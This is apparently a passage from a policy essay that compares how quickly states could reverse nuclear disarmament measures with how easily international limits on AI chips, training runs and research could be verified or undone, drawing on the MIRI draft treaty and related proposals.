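The engineers solved the problem in 2008. GAO put the additional cost at $69 million and the delay to the first refurbished warhead at about a year. That is a small setback for a programme of this size, but engineers had started preparing for production years earlier. They also had laboratories and surviving samples of the material, both of which a completely disarmed state might lack.

The United States has since restored production of another material in much the same way. In November 2026 the NNSA approved Y-12 to make "binary" alloy for the first time in 20 years, according to the Department of Energy's *U.S. Restores Key Nuclear Weapons Manufacturing Capability After 20 Years* (2026). Y-12 uses the alloy for radiation cases, which enclose essential parts of a warhead. The agency had been using a limited supply made years before, so it had no urgent reason to restart production.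 Experts from two weapons laboratories checked the process and the product before the NNSA gave its approval.

### Skills that nobody wrote down

Ritchie's argument about tacit knowledge draws on a 1995 article in the *American Journal of Sociology* by Donald MacKenzie and Graham Spinardi, two sociologists at the University of Edinburgh. The article was published before the Fogbank problem arose.

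Building a nuclear weapon takes more than explicit knowledge, the kind that people can put into a formula or drawing. The founders of Los Alamos expected a fairly small team to be able to build a bomb, since physicists already understood the principle. By 1945 the laboratory had several thousand staff, because making a working weapon required much more experiment and craft than the founders had foreseen.

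MacKenzie and Spinardi then looked at countries that built the bomb after the United States. The Soviet Union had a detailed description of the American plutonium bomb from the spy Klaus Fuchs, but still needed four years from the start of its crash programme in 1945 to its first test. Britain had scientists who had worked at Los Alamos, but took nearly six years from its January 1947 decision to build a bomb to its first test. Since both countries took years despite having much of the explicit knowledge from the beginning, MacKenzie and Spinardi thought that both had partly had to reinvent the bomb.

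This comparison does not isolate the effect of skill. Both countries also had to build reactors and produce plutonium, which would have taken years even with a full team of experienced designers.

MacKenzie and Spinardi's interviews with American weapon designers are better evidence. The designers said that equations and computer models could not settle every question, and that they relied on judgement to decide whether a design change was safe. They had developed this judgement by working with experienced colleagues and seeing their predictions succeed or fail in nuclear tests. MacKenzie and Spinardi concluded that if testing ended and these designers retired without successors, much of their knowledge would be lost.

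A disarmed state would lose its weapons expertise slowly. Mayhew and colleagues describe how South Africa struggled to find work for its weapons scientists after it disarmed, and how 16 of them threatened to sell sensitive information. The scientists later admitted that they had been bluffing to get a better retirement package, but the threat was credible because they still knew how to make the weapons.

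### Old designs and cruder weapons

Mayhew and colleagues accept that expertise fades, but think losing it would only delay a determined state. The essential ideas behind nuclear weapons are about 80 years old. A new generation could recover them or work them out again, though its first design might be more primitive.

In the 1960s, the Livermore laboratory asked a few young physicists with no weapons experience to design a nuclear bomb from published sources. By 1967 they had produced a plutonium design that the laboratory's experts considered credible. They did not have to obtain plutonium, shape a pit or build anything, so the experiment did not test the manufacturing skills that the United States had trouble recovering. It does suggest that a disarmed state could replace its designers faster than its machinists and chemists.

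A state that accepted a simpler bomb could also avoid some of the hardest manufacturing. A single-stage bomb would not need Fogbank or a radiation case, which are used in two-stage warheads. South Africa was confident enough in its simple uranium bombs to build an arsenal of them without ever carrying out a nuclear test.

The rebuilt weapons would be larger, less reliable and fewer. A large bomb that only an aircraft could carry would be a poor substitute for the warheads on a British or American submarine, and a government might hesitate to stake its survival on a bomb it had never tested. MacKenzie and Spinardi's argument, like Ritchie's, is much weaker if the state would settle for ten bombs of any kind.

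### Closed plants in France and North Korea

France began dismantling its fissile material plants at Marcoule and Pierrelatte in 1996, and 19 years later it had spent only a third of the expected cost, according to the French report that Norway and the United Kingdom quote. France has never tried to reopen these plants or its Pacific test site, so its experience doesn't show how long reversal would take. It would probably need less than the five years that Mayhew and colleagues estimate for step 7, because it has a large civil enrichment plant and a civil reprocessing plant. However, it would have to convert these plants or divert their products, and European inspectors monitor both plants. France also has a stock of military fissile material, so it could make more warheads without reopening any of the closed sites.

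North Korea disabled its plants more cheaply and reversed the work much faster. In 2007 it agreed to disable three facilities at Yongbyon: a reactor that produced plutonium, the plant that separated it and the factory that made the reactor's fuel. American officials wanted measures that would take about a year to undo. Workers removed equipment and began unloading fuel from the reactor, and in June 2008 they blew up its cooling tower in front of television cameras.

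In April 2009 North Korea expelled the inspectors. It later announced that it had finished separating the plutonium from the unloaded fuel by the end of August, less than five months after the expulsion. The reactor stayed shut until 2013. The government said that April that it would restart the reactor, and by September satellite images showed signs that it was running. North Korea had not rebuilt the cooling tower, whose demolition had been the most dramatic part of the disablement, because it could cool the reactor with river water instead.

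When North Korea blew up tunnel entrances at its Punggye-ri test site in May 2018, no technical experts were present to check how much of each tunnel had collapsed. In 2022 satellite images showed new digging at one of the tunnels, and the IAEA reported that June that North Korea had apparently reopened it. The digging took only a few months.

Because North Korea never disarmed and kept the same staff throughout, its record is a poor guide to how long rebuilding would take in a state whose experts have retired. But it shows how fast a government can undo partial measures when it wants to. It also supports distinguishing between disabling a plant and demolishing it, a distinction Mayhew and colleagues partly blur by putting both in the same step.

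### Why an emergency effort would be faster

Much of the delay in the United States had causes that a government could remove in an emergency. The most important was that the country did not need new pits, because it already had thousands of usable ones. Spaulding and Asplund argue in *The US government's dangerous rush to produce new plutonium pits* (2026) that it still has no pressing reason to make more. They cite a 2006 finding by JASON, a group of scientists who advise the Pentagon, that most pits should last at least 100 years. The pits in today's stockpile are roughly 37 to 48 years old.

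Congress and successive administrations could keep changing the plan because there was no urgent need. They disagreed about how many pits the country needed and whether it could afford several large projects at once. A government that feared attack would probably choose one plan and fund it.

A government in a hurry would also accept lower standards. The NNSA had to show, without exploding one, that its new W88 pits would work, which Medalia describes as a major early challenge. It also had to carry out environmental reviews and protect its workers. Spaulding and Asplund recount that in 2011 Los Alamos staff placed plutonium rods dangerously close together for a photograph, which led to the laboratory's plutonium facility being shut down for several years. A government in a hurry might have restarted work within days.

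The Manhattan Project, the usual example of what urgency can do, produced the first nuclear weapons in about four years with almost no existing nuclear industry. Its managers pursued uranium and plutonium at the same time and tried several methods of enrichment, so that one failure would not stop the effort. They built the first large plutonium reactor in about a year. A disarmed state would already know that a bomb works and would have far better computers and machine tools.

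Money and urgency would not remove every delay. The Energy Department spent $225 million on a plutonium processing building at Rocky Flats, finished it in 1981 and closed it after a month of operation in 1982 because the new technology did not work. In 1987, Los Alamos completed a storage building so badly designed that nobody could ever use it. Both failures came while the United States was still producing pits on a large scale, so lost skills do not explain them. GAO's *Nuclear Security Enterprise* (2026) attributes more recent overruns to poor management by contractors, weak suppliers and rising prices. An emergency might worsen the shortage of suppliers, since the government would want everything at once.

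Lower safety standards can also cause delays. The year before the FBI raid, Rocky Flats closed another processing building after three employees were exposed to plutonium dust. The building was the country's only source of reprocessed plutonium, and most of the plant's work stopped. A state rebuilding in haste might have only one such building, and a serious fire or radiation accident there could delay it longer than skipping precautions had saved.

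The American experience may understate the problem. Throughout the delays, the United States had its plutonium, its design laboratories, a working plutonium facility and thousands of finished warheads to study. A state that had completed most of the nine steps would have none of these. It might work far more urgently than the NNSA, but it would have much more to rebuild.

Rebuilding quickly would make the work easier to detect. The Manhattan Project employed more than 100,000 people at its peak, and its managers kept it secret in wartime, before satellites or international inspectors existed. A disarmed state that tried to rebuild its enrichment plants at the same pace would need large construction sites and specialised equipment at short notice.

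## What carries over to AI chips and data centres

Nuclear arms control has become a common model for proposals to limit advanced AI by international agreement. *The Nuclear Analogy in AI Governance Research* (Hatz, 2025) reviews 43 scholarly works that draw on the analogy. Several detailed proposals would restrict the hardware AI developers depend on, so they raise the same practical questions as limits on weapons plants and fissile material. Other states would want to know how quickly a rival could undo the restriction, and whether they would notice in time to respond.

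### Chips, training and weights

An AI chip is a processor designed to do many simple calculations at once. Developers link thousands of these chips in data centres, large buildings that use a lot of electricity. During training, the chips repeatedly adjust the billions of numbers inside a model, called its weights, until it performs well. Anyone with a copy of the weights and enough chips can run the model, and running one copy takes far fewer chips than training did.

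The *International AI Safety Report 2026* (2026) attributes progress in AI to computing power, algorithms and data. The computing power used to train the largest models has grown about fivefold a year. Better algorithms have also cut the computing power needed for the same performance by a factor of roughly two to six each year. A limit on chips alone would leave developers free to improve the algorithms and the data.

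### The nearest counterparts

*An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence* (Scher, Abecassis and colleagues, 2025) contains a full draft treaty, with nuclear and other precedents for its articles. The treaty, from the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), an American research group, would halt progress towards AI that is substantially smarter than people at all cognitive tasks. Scher and colleagues think such a system could cause human extinction. The table combines their comparisons with further ones, marked as inferences.

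| Part of a weapons programme | Nearest AI counterpart | Who makes the comparison | Main difference |
|---|---|---|---|
| Fissile material | AI chips | Scher and colleagues, who liken monitoring chips to IAEA safeguards | Developers need fewer chips each year for the same result |
| Enrichment and reprocessing plants | Chip factories and their machines | Scher and colleagues | A few companies dominate chip production |
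| Warheads | Weights of a dangerous model | Scher and colleagues for a future superintelligence; an inference for existing models | Anyone who has the file can copy it |
| Weapon designs and skills | Algorithms and the people who develop them | Scher and colleagues | The knowledge is still improving quickly |
| Dismantlement | Deleting the weights | Inference | Nobody can show that no copy remains |

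Fissile material is probably the most useful comparison for chips. Both are hard to make, and inspectors can count both. Chips are easier to inspect than warheads in one respect. They are commercial products, so an inspector could run a test program on one to confirm that it was real, whereas a warhead's secret design calls for an information barrier. With AI, the secrets are in the models and data that the chips process, so inspectors would need to protect those instead.

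Chip production is also unusually concentrated, unlike uranium enrichment, which several countries have mastered separately. TSMC in Taiwan makes about 90% of the most advanced processors, the Dutch company ASML is the only maker of a machine needed to produce them, and two or three companies dominate the specialised memory. But Scher and colleagues point out that China is building its own supply chain.

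The comparison between model weights and warheads is the weakest. Inspectors can follow a warhead from its missile to a store, but they would learn nothing about copies elsewhere by watching a company delete a model. Undeclared warheads pose the same problem, but it is more severe for models because a hidden copy costs almost nothing to keep and emits no radiation. Limits on the capacity to make dangerous models are therefore much easier to verify than the deletion of existing ones.

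Scher and colleagues estimate that by mid-2025 developers had trained 50 to 100 models above the size limit they propose, and many of those developers had published the weights. Their draft would not try to recall these models, only to prevent large modifications. It aims to stop anyone from training a dangerous model. If that failed, inspectors would have to control what people ran on their chips as well as what they trained, which would be much more intrusive.

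Fujimoto and Benz (2026), in *AI Researchers Must Help Lead Arms Control to Mitigate Military AI Risks*, cite three further differences identified by Henry Kissinger and Graham Allison. Private companies lead AI development, whereas governments led nuclear weapons development. AI is digital and does not need the same physical infrastructure. It also changes so fast that negotiators may be discussing outdated technology. The point about infrastructure applies to weights and algorithms but much less to chips, which is why most proposals start with hardware.

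### What the draft treaty would require

The MIRI draft bans training runs that use more than 10²⁴ calculations in total and requires approval for those above 10²². The Chinese model DeepSeek-V3, which was near the state of the art in 2025, took about three times the upper limit. Scher and colleagues would rather limit what a model can do, but nobody can reliably predict that before training it, so they limit calculations instead. As algorithms improve, the same number of calculations can produce a more capable model, whereas the military significance of a kilogram of plutonium has changed little in decades.

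The hardware rules apply to any cluster more powerful than 16 H100s. The H100 is an Nvidia chip, since overtaken by faster ones, that serves as a unit of measurement. Sixteen of them cost about $500,000 in 2025. They would need about a week to reach the level at which approval is required, and two years to reach the ban. States would have 120 days to find all larger clusters, register them and bring them into declared sites. Several other provisions resemble nuclear ones:

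- Inspectors would track new chips from the factory to the data centre, and the parties could cap annual production so that no state built up the capacity for a quick breakout.
- Broken or surplus chips would count as working until inspectors had certified their destruction.
- If inspectors could not tell what a group of chips was doing, its owner would have to switch it off, and they would keep checking that it stayed off.
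- States would restrict research into more efficient training methods and better AI chips.
- A state could leave after 12 months' notice, but would first have to give up or permanently disable its large chip clusters and its equipment for making advanced chips.

The last rule addresses a weakness that North Korea exposed when it left the Non-Proliferation Treaty and kept its plants. But a government leaving to build superintelligence would have little reason to hand over its chips, so the draft allows other states to respond with sanctions, cyberattacks and, as a last resort, military strikes.

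The draft would also let the United States or China block inspections on its own territory. A state could ask for a challenge inspection of a suspected site, but the treaty's executive council would have to approve it by consensus, and those two countries would be the council's only initial members. Each would still have its own intelligence agencies, but the treaty would give the rest of the world little help against the two countries most able to break it.

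Al Ramiah, Koopmanschap and colleagues (2025) propose a similar global "Compute Pause Button", which would restrict access to computing power through technical controls, tracking and regulation. AI Futures Project's *AI 2040* sets out Plan A, a more permissive scheme in which the United States and China delay superintelligence until 2040. They let the number of chips grow under joint control and pause the most advanced development for the last five years of the delay.

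### Checking what the chips are doing

Ankit Panda, a nuclear policy analyst, thinks AI specialists often confuse two kinds of nuclear verification. *Trust, but P(verify)* (Panda, 2026), which he wrote with James McKeon, distinguishes IAEA safeguards on civil programmes from arms control verification, which has no standard form and lets states check each other against negotiated limits. The MIRI draft would need both. Watching commercial data centres for banned training resembles safeguards, while checking that America and China have each declared all their chips is closer to arms control.

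*Nuclear Arms Control Verification and Lessons for AI Treaties* (Baker, 2023) was an early study of what AI agreements could learn from nuclear verification. *Verifying International Agreements on AI* (Baker, Kulp and colleagues, 2025) worked out the technical side in much more detail. It divides the task into checking that declared uses of chips are what the owner says they are, and checking that there are no undeclared uses. Nuclear inspectors make a similar distinction between a correct declaration and a complete one.

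They describe six ways to find violations. Three are whistleblowers, interviews with staff and national intelligence. The other three are technical: security features inside the chips, devices that intercept data passing between chips, and sensors that measure such things as power use. For example, inspectors could rerun a sample of the declared work on computers they trusted and compare the results. They could then use power meters to check whether the declared work accounted for all the electricity the data centre had used.

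Baker and colleagues think each method could eventually provide meaningful evidence by itself. The three technical methods need substantial research first, because a determined state could probably get round today's versions. The others could start sooner, but nobody knows how well they would work. The methods are also not fully independent, because an undeclared data centre would escape all three technical checks, and finding it would depend on people and intelligence gathering.

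Larger hidden sites are easier to find. Scher and colleagues think intelligence agencies could probably find one with the computing power of 10,000 H100s, are unsure about 1,000, and expect anything below 100 to be difficult. Under the assumptions they use for 16 chips, a hidden site with 1,000 chips could reach the banned training level in about 12 days. A training run a hundred times larger would take more than three years. A state could therefore break the rule quickly in secret, but would struggle to train a model far above the limit unless its algorithms improved.

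Instead of waiting for new technology, AI Frontiers' *An International AI Slowdown Is Ready Whenever Politicians Are* proposes placing American and Chinese inspectors inside the leading AI companies, with broad physical access and permission to read messages and work logs. This would make hidden research at those companies much harder, but it would also expose each country's methods to the other. *Agreements Have a Clock* (Gan, 2026), an economic model of an AI pause between two rivals, suggests why the leader might object. In its main example, learning from the leader accounts for 81% of the follower's initial progress. Inspectors who took methods home could narrow the gap that made the leader feel safe enough to pause.

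### How easily a state could undo each measure

Scher and colleagues discuss most of the hardware measures below but do not rank them. The order and the rough times are inferences from what a state would have to do to restart training.

| Measure | What undoing it would take | How others could check it |
|---|---|---|
| Switch the chips off | Restoring power, within hours | Power and heat readings, cameras, inspectors on site |
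| Convert them to running existing models | Replacing slow cables with fast ones, within days or weeks | Data interception between chips, rerunning samples of declared work |
| Put them in monitored storage | Breaking the seals and reinstalling the chips, within weeks or months | Serial numbers, seals, cameras, tests on random samples |
| Disable them | Defeating a lock or repairing damage, which could take days or prove impossible | Tests on random samples, expert study of the lock |
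| Destroy them | Buying or making new chips, within months if a factory still works and possibly a decade if none does | Watching the destruction, matching serial numbers to sales records |

Conversion ranks low because the chips, the building and the staff all stay in place, much as the centrifuges do when an enrichment plant switches to reactor fuel. Training needs much faster connections between chips than running a finished model does, at least with the methods of 2025, so slow cables could prevent training while still allowing finished models to run. But conversion has a large advantage for the public, who could keep using the AI services they already have.

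Disabling measures vary in how hard they are to reverse, as they did at Yongbyon, where North Korea undid some within months. Unplugging a part is easy to undo, while a switch that permanently disables a chip is almost as irreversible as shredding it. A lock that opens only with another government's approval falls between the two. Scher and colleagues suggest making new chips with locks that need regular approval from several states. If one state broke the agreement, the others would stop approving its chips.

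A state could not easily reverse such a lock alone, but the parties could reverse it together within minutes. Nuclear disarmament has no close equivalent, because anyone who holds plutonium can use it without another country's permission. The lock would have to be secure against the chip's owner, who would have physical access to it and skilled engineers on site. As with the British and Norwegian information barrier, both sides would also need to know that nobody had tampered with the design. Scher and colleagues cite a 2024 estimate that locks robust enough for this would take two to five years to develop, and they had seen little progress since.

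Destroying chips is the only measure on the list that inspectors could verify just once, though they would still have to watch for new chips. A state that shredded its chips but kept a working chip factory would be in much the same position as one that had destroyed its pits but kept the pit factory. If states had dismantled both the chips and the supply chain, Scher and colleagues think a country might need a decade or more to build the necessary infrastructure. This is a judgement, with no calculation behind it and no real case to test it against. As with American pit production, an emergency effort might be much faster.

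### Why fewer chips may be enough

Better algorithms would gradually undo any cut in hardware. Suppose governments reduce the computing power available for training by a factor of *R*, and that developers need *g* times less of it each year to train a model of a given ability. After *t* years they need *g*ᵗ times less. The improvement has offset the cut when *g*ᵗ equals *R*, which gives:

*t* = ln *R* ÷ ln *g*

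*A Rosetta Stone for AI Benchmarks* (Ho, Denain and colleagues, 2025) estimates the yearly gain at about sixfold. At that rate, the time for a hundredfold cut is ln *R* / ln *g* = 4.61 / 1.79, or about 2.6 years. The table shows the result for other cuts and rates.

| Yearly gain in efficiency | Tenfold cut | Hundredfold cut | Thousandfold cut |
|---|---|---|---|
| Sixfold | 1.3 years | 2.6 years | 3.9 years |
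| Threefold | 2.1 years | 4.2 years | 6.3 years |
| Twofold | 3.3 years | 6.6 years | 10 years |
| 1.2-fold (invented, for strict research limits) | 12.6 years | 25.3 years | 37.9 years |

Scher and colleagues use the threefold figure, from a 2024 study. Slowing the research has a far greater effect than destroying the last few chips. At the sixfold rate, destroying 99.9% of the chips instead of 99% would delay developers by only 1.3 more years.

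Nothing like this happens with fissile material. If the plutonium needed for a warhead fell sixfold each year, four kilograms would become about 19 grams in three years. An accounting error of 500 kilograms, now enough for about 125 warheads, would then be enough for 27,000. Chip inspectors would face a milder version. At a threefold yearly gain, after about two and a half years one H100 could do what 16 did at the start, so the draft's limit on unmonitored clusters would have to fall from 16 chips to one. Eventually inspectors would have to worry about home computers. Scher and colleagues doubt anyone could monitor those and do not think anyone should.

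New chips would shorten the delay further. If the remaining computing power also grew by a factor of *h* each year, the formula would become *t* = ln *R* ÷ ln(*gh*). If efficiency grew sixfold and computing power doubled each year, a hundredfold cut would cause a delay of 1.9 years. If efficiency gains were held to 1.2-fold a year, the delay would be 5.3 years, compared with 25.3 years without new chips. Limits on research and limits on chip production therefore depend heavily on each other. Hardware also gets about 1.3 times cheaper each year, according to *Mechanisms to Verify International Agreements About AI Development* (2025), so a hidden programme with a fixed budget could buy a little more each year.

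The formula assumes that algorithms keep improving at the same rate after the cut, which may be too pessimistic because researchers need chips to test their ideas. In a model of AI capability, Gan assumes that research speed is proportional to the square root of the computing power devoted to it, so a hundredfold cut would slow research tenfold. If the same held for efficiency research, a sixfold yearly gain would fall to about 1.2-fold, and better algorithms would take around 26 years to offset the cut. But the square root is only an assumption, and nobody has measured how so large a cut would affect research.

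Progress could also come in jumps. The transformer, the design behind today's language models, cut the computing power needed by a factor of about 7.2, equal to roughly two years' progress at the threefold rate. A secret discovery of that kind could let a rival rebuild faster without any change to its data centres that inspectors could see.

To enforce limits on AI research, Scher and colleagues would have inspectors interview researchers and keep track of their jobs. They estimate that the leading AI companies employ about 5,000 technical researchers, of whom perhaps a few hundred are critical. As a precedent, they cite the science centre that found civilian work for Soviet weapons scientists. Inspectors could also check approved training runs for unfamiliar methods, which would suggest that someone had done forbidden research. Scher and colleagues concede that a few people working on a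 new approach with ordinary computers might escape notice.

Ritchie expects nuclear weapons skills to fade as people retire, but AI skills may fade more slowly because much of the knowledge is in published papers and code. Models can also do some of the research now, so a state that kept its best models during a pause would keep some of its ability to do research. IFP, an American think tank, reports that over 1,300 employees of frontier AI companies called in July 2026 for the US government to build the capacity to pace automated AI research through international coordination.

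### A pause that becomes easier to break

Gan's model estimates something like warning time for AI. In it, two countries stop developing more capable AI but go on building data centres, so their computing power doubles every six months. The follower starts six months behind. If it secretly resumed work at the start of the pause, it would need 12 months to catch up. After one year of pause it would need 8.6 months, and after two years 5.7 months. The time falls even though neither country has cheated during the pause and the gap between their models is the same, because the follower has far more chips for a sudden effort.

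Suppose the leader needs ten months to detect the attempt. It would have two months' warning if the attempt began at the start of the pause, but if the attempt began a year later, the follower would overtake the leader before anyone noticed. A disarmed state's rebuilding time could shrink similarly if it kept expanding its civil enrichment plants.

Gan also estimates when the pause would stop being worth its cost. As the time to respond shrinks, each country has to spend more on monitoring to deter the other from cheating. In the main example, the cost exceeds the benefit after about 19 months. Halving the cost of monitoring extends this to nearly 32 months, while doubling it means the countries never agree to a pause. These figures depend on illustrative values that Gan chose. The model counts only the resources spent on monitoring, not the secrets that inspectors might learn, so real governments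 might end the pause sooner.

The assumption that a country loses as soon as its rival overtakes its paused models is questionable. In Gan's example, a leader that waited out a three-year pause would still reach the most advanced stage first, because its research is faster. But the general result does not depend on the exact dates. In the model, the time to respond shrinks because computing power keeps growing, so a cap on chip production would slow or stop this. This is a good argument for the production cap in the MIRI draft and a problem for Plan A, which lets computing power grow before a five-year pause.

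### Destroying the chips or keeping them under watch

The best argument for destroying chips and factories is the time it would gain. A state that wanted superintelligence would first need to rebuild a long and conspicuous supply chain, and others could intervene well before it finished. Destruction also would not depend on locks that engineers might defeat or inspectors who might have to leave. It would make copied weights less dangerous too, because nobody could run them on a large scale.

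Keeping the chips also creates a danger if the agreement collapses. *Risk Ceilings and Development Deadlines* (2026) describes how a company could resume after a pause with more computing power than before, then pass through the later stages of development faster than if it had never stopped. Forethought's *Plan A’s problem with dry tinder* argues that if a shortage of computing power would otherwise have kept AI progress fairly gradual, a large stock of idle chips could suddenly accelerate it and greatly increase the risk of an AI takeover.

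But destroying the chips would be very expensive, and most of the loss would fall on people who had nothing to do with dangerous training. Businesses, hospitals and scientists use the same chips to run existing models. Safety researchers need them too, so destroying them could slow the work that would make it safe to end the pause. Scher and colleagues considered destruction but decided that the longer breakout time was not clearly worth giving up all AI chips, since they think inspectors can track chips and verify how people use them.

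Supporters of nuclear disarmament generally hope that states will never want the weapons back, whereas MIRI and the AI Futures Project both expect restrictions on AI to end once developers know how to build superintelligence safely. They therefore have reason to prevent any single government or company from ending a pause alone, but not to make the pause as hard to undo as possible. A government unsure how dangerous AI will be might also accept a pause that it could later help to lift, even though it would refuse to shred hardware worth hundreds of billions of dollars.

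Plan A tries to get the benefits of both by making the chips easy to destroy. America would put nearly all its data centres in Mongolia, within China's reach, and the chips would stop working unless China kept sending them coded permission to continue. China's data centres would be in Canada, under the same arrangement with America. If either country broke the deal, the other could shut down or destroy the violator's chips. The plan therefore depends on the data centres being vulnerable to attack, whereas weaponless deterrence requires each side's plants to survive one.

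The plan should discourage a deliberate breakout, because the country that started one would lose most of its chips first. A mistaken accusation could be almost as damaging, since each government could destroy the other's data centres within hours and might fear waiting too long. The plan also relies on locks that do not exist yet. Astral Codex Ten's *AI Chip Regulation Is Not A Dystopian Surveillance State*, a defence of Plan A's chip rules, says the two countries could use cruder kill switches until the locks are ready. *Five counterintuitive insights from Plan A*, by one of the scheme's creators, calls the collapse of the deal a bigger and more underrated risk than secret projects.

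Destroying specialised chips would also bring diminishing returns, much as under the spent fuel standard. Once AI chips were harder to obtain than an equivalent number of ordinary computers, eliminating more of them would add little. That point is still far off. Astral Codex Ten reports Plan A's estimate that training one frontier model would take 5 to 10% of all the world's phones and computers linked together. It also reports that the largest training run spread over many locations has reached only about 0.1% of frontier scale. Better algorithms would reduce the number of devices needed and make larger distributed runs easier.

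A compromise would be to stop making AI chips and keep the existing ones under inspection. Scher and colleagues mention a production ban as a fallback if monitoring the factories proves impossible. Most AI chips last only a few years, whereas a pit may last a century, so the stock of chips would shrink without anyone destroying it. People could keep using current AI services in the meantime, and the parties could restart production if they agreed it was safe. The weak point would be that owners could quickly restart any factory they had kept in working order.

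Panda and McKeon observe that politics has obstructed nuclear verification more than technology has, and they expect the same for AI. They still advise specialists to do the technical work before an opportunity arises. For a pause that governments can lift, this would mean developing reliable locks, training inspectors and compiling a register of chips. Without these, governments would have to either keep switched-off chips under constant guard or destroy them.
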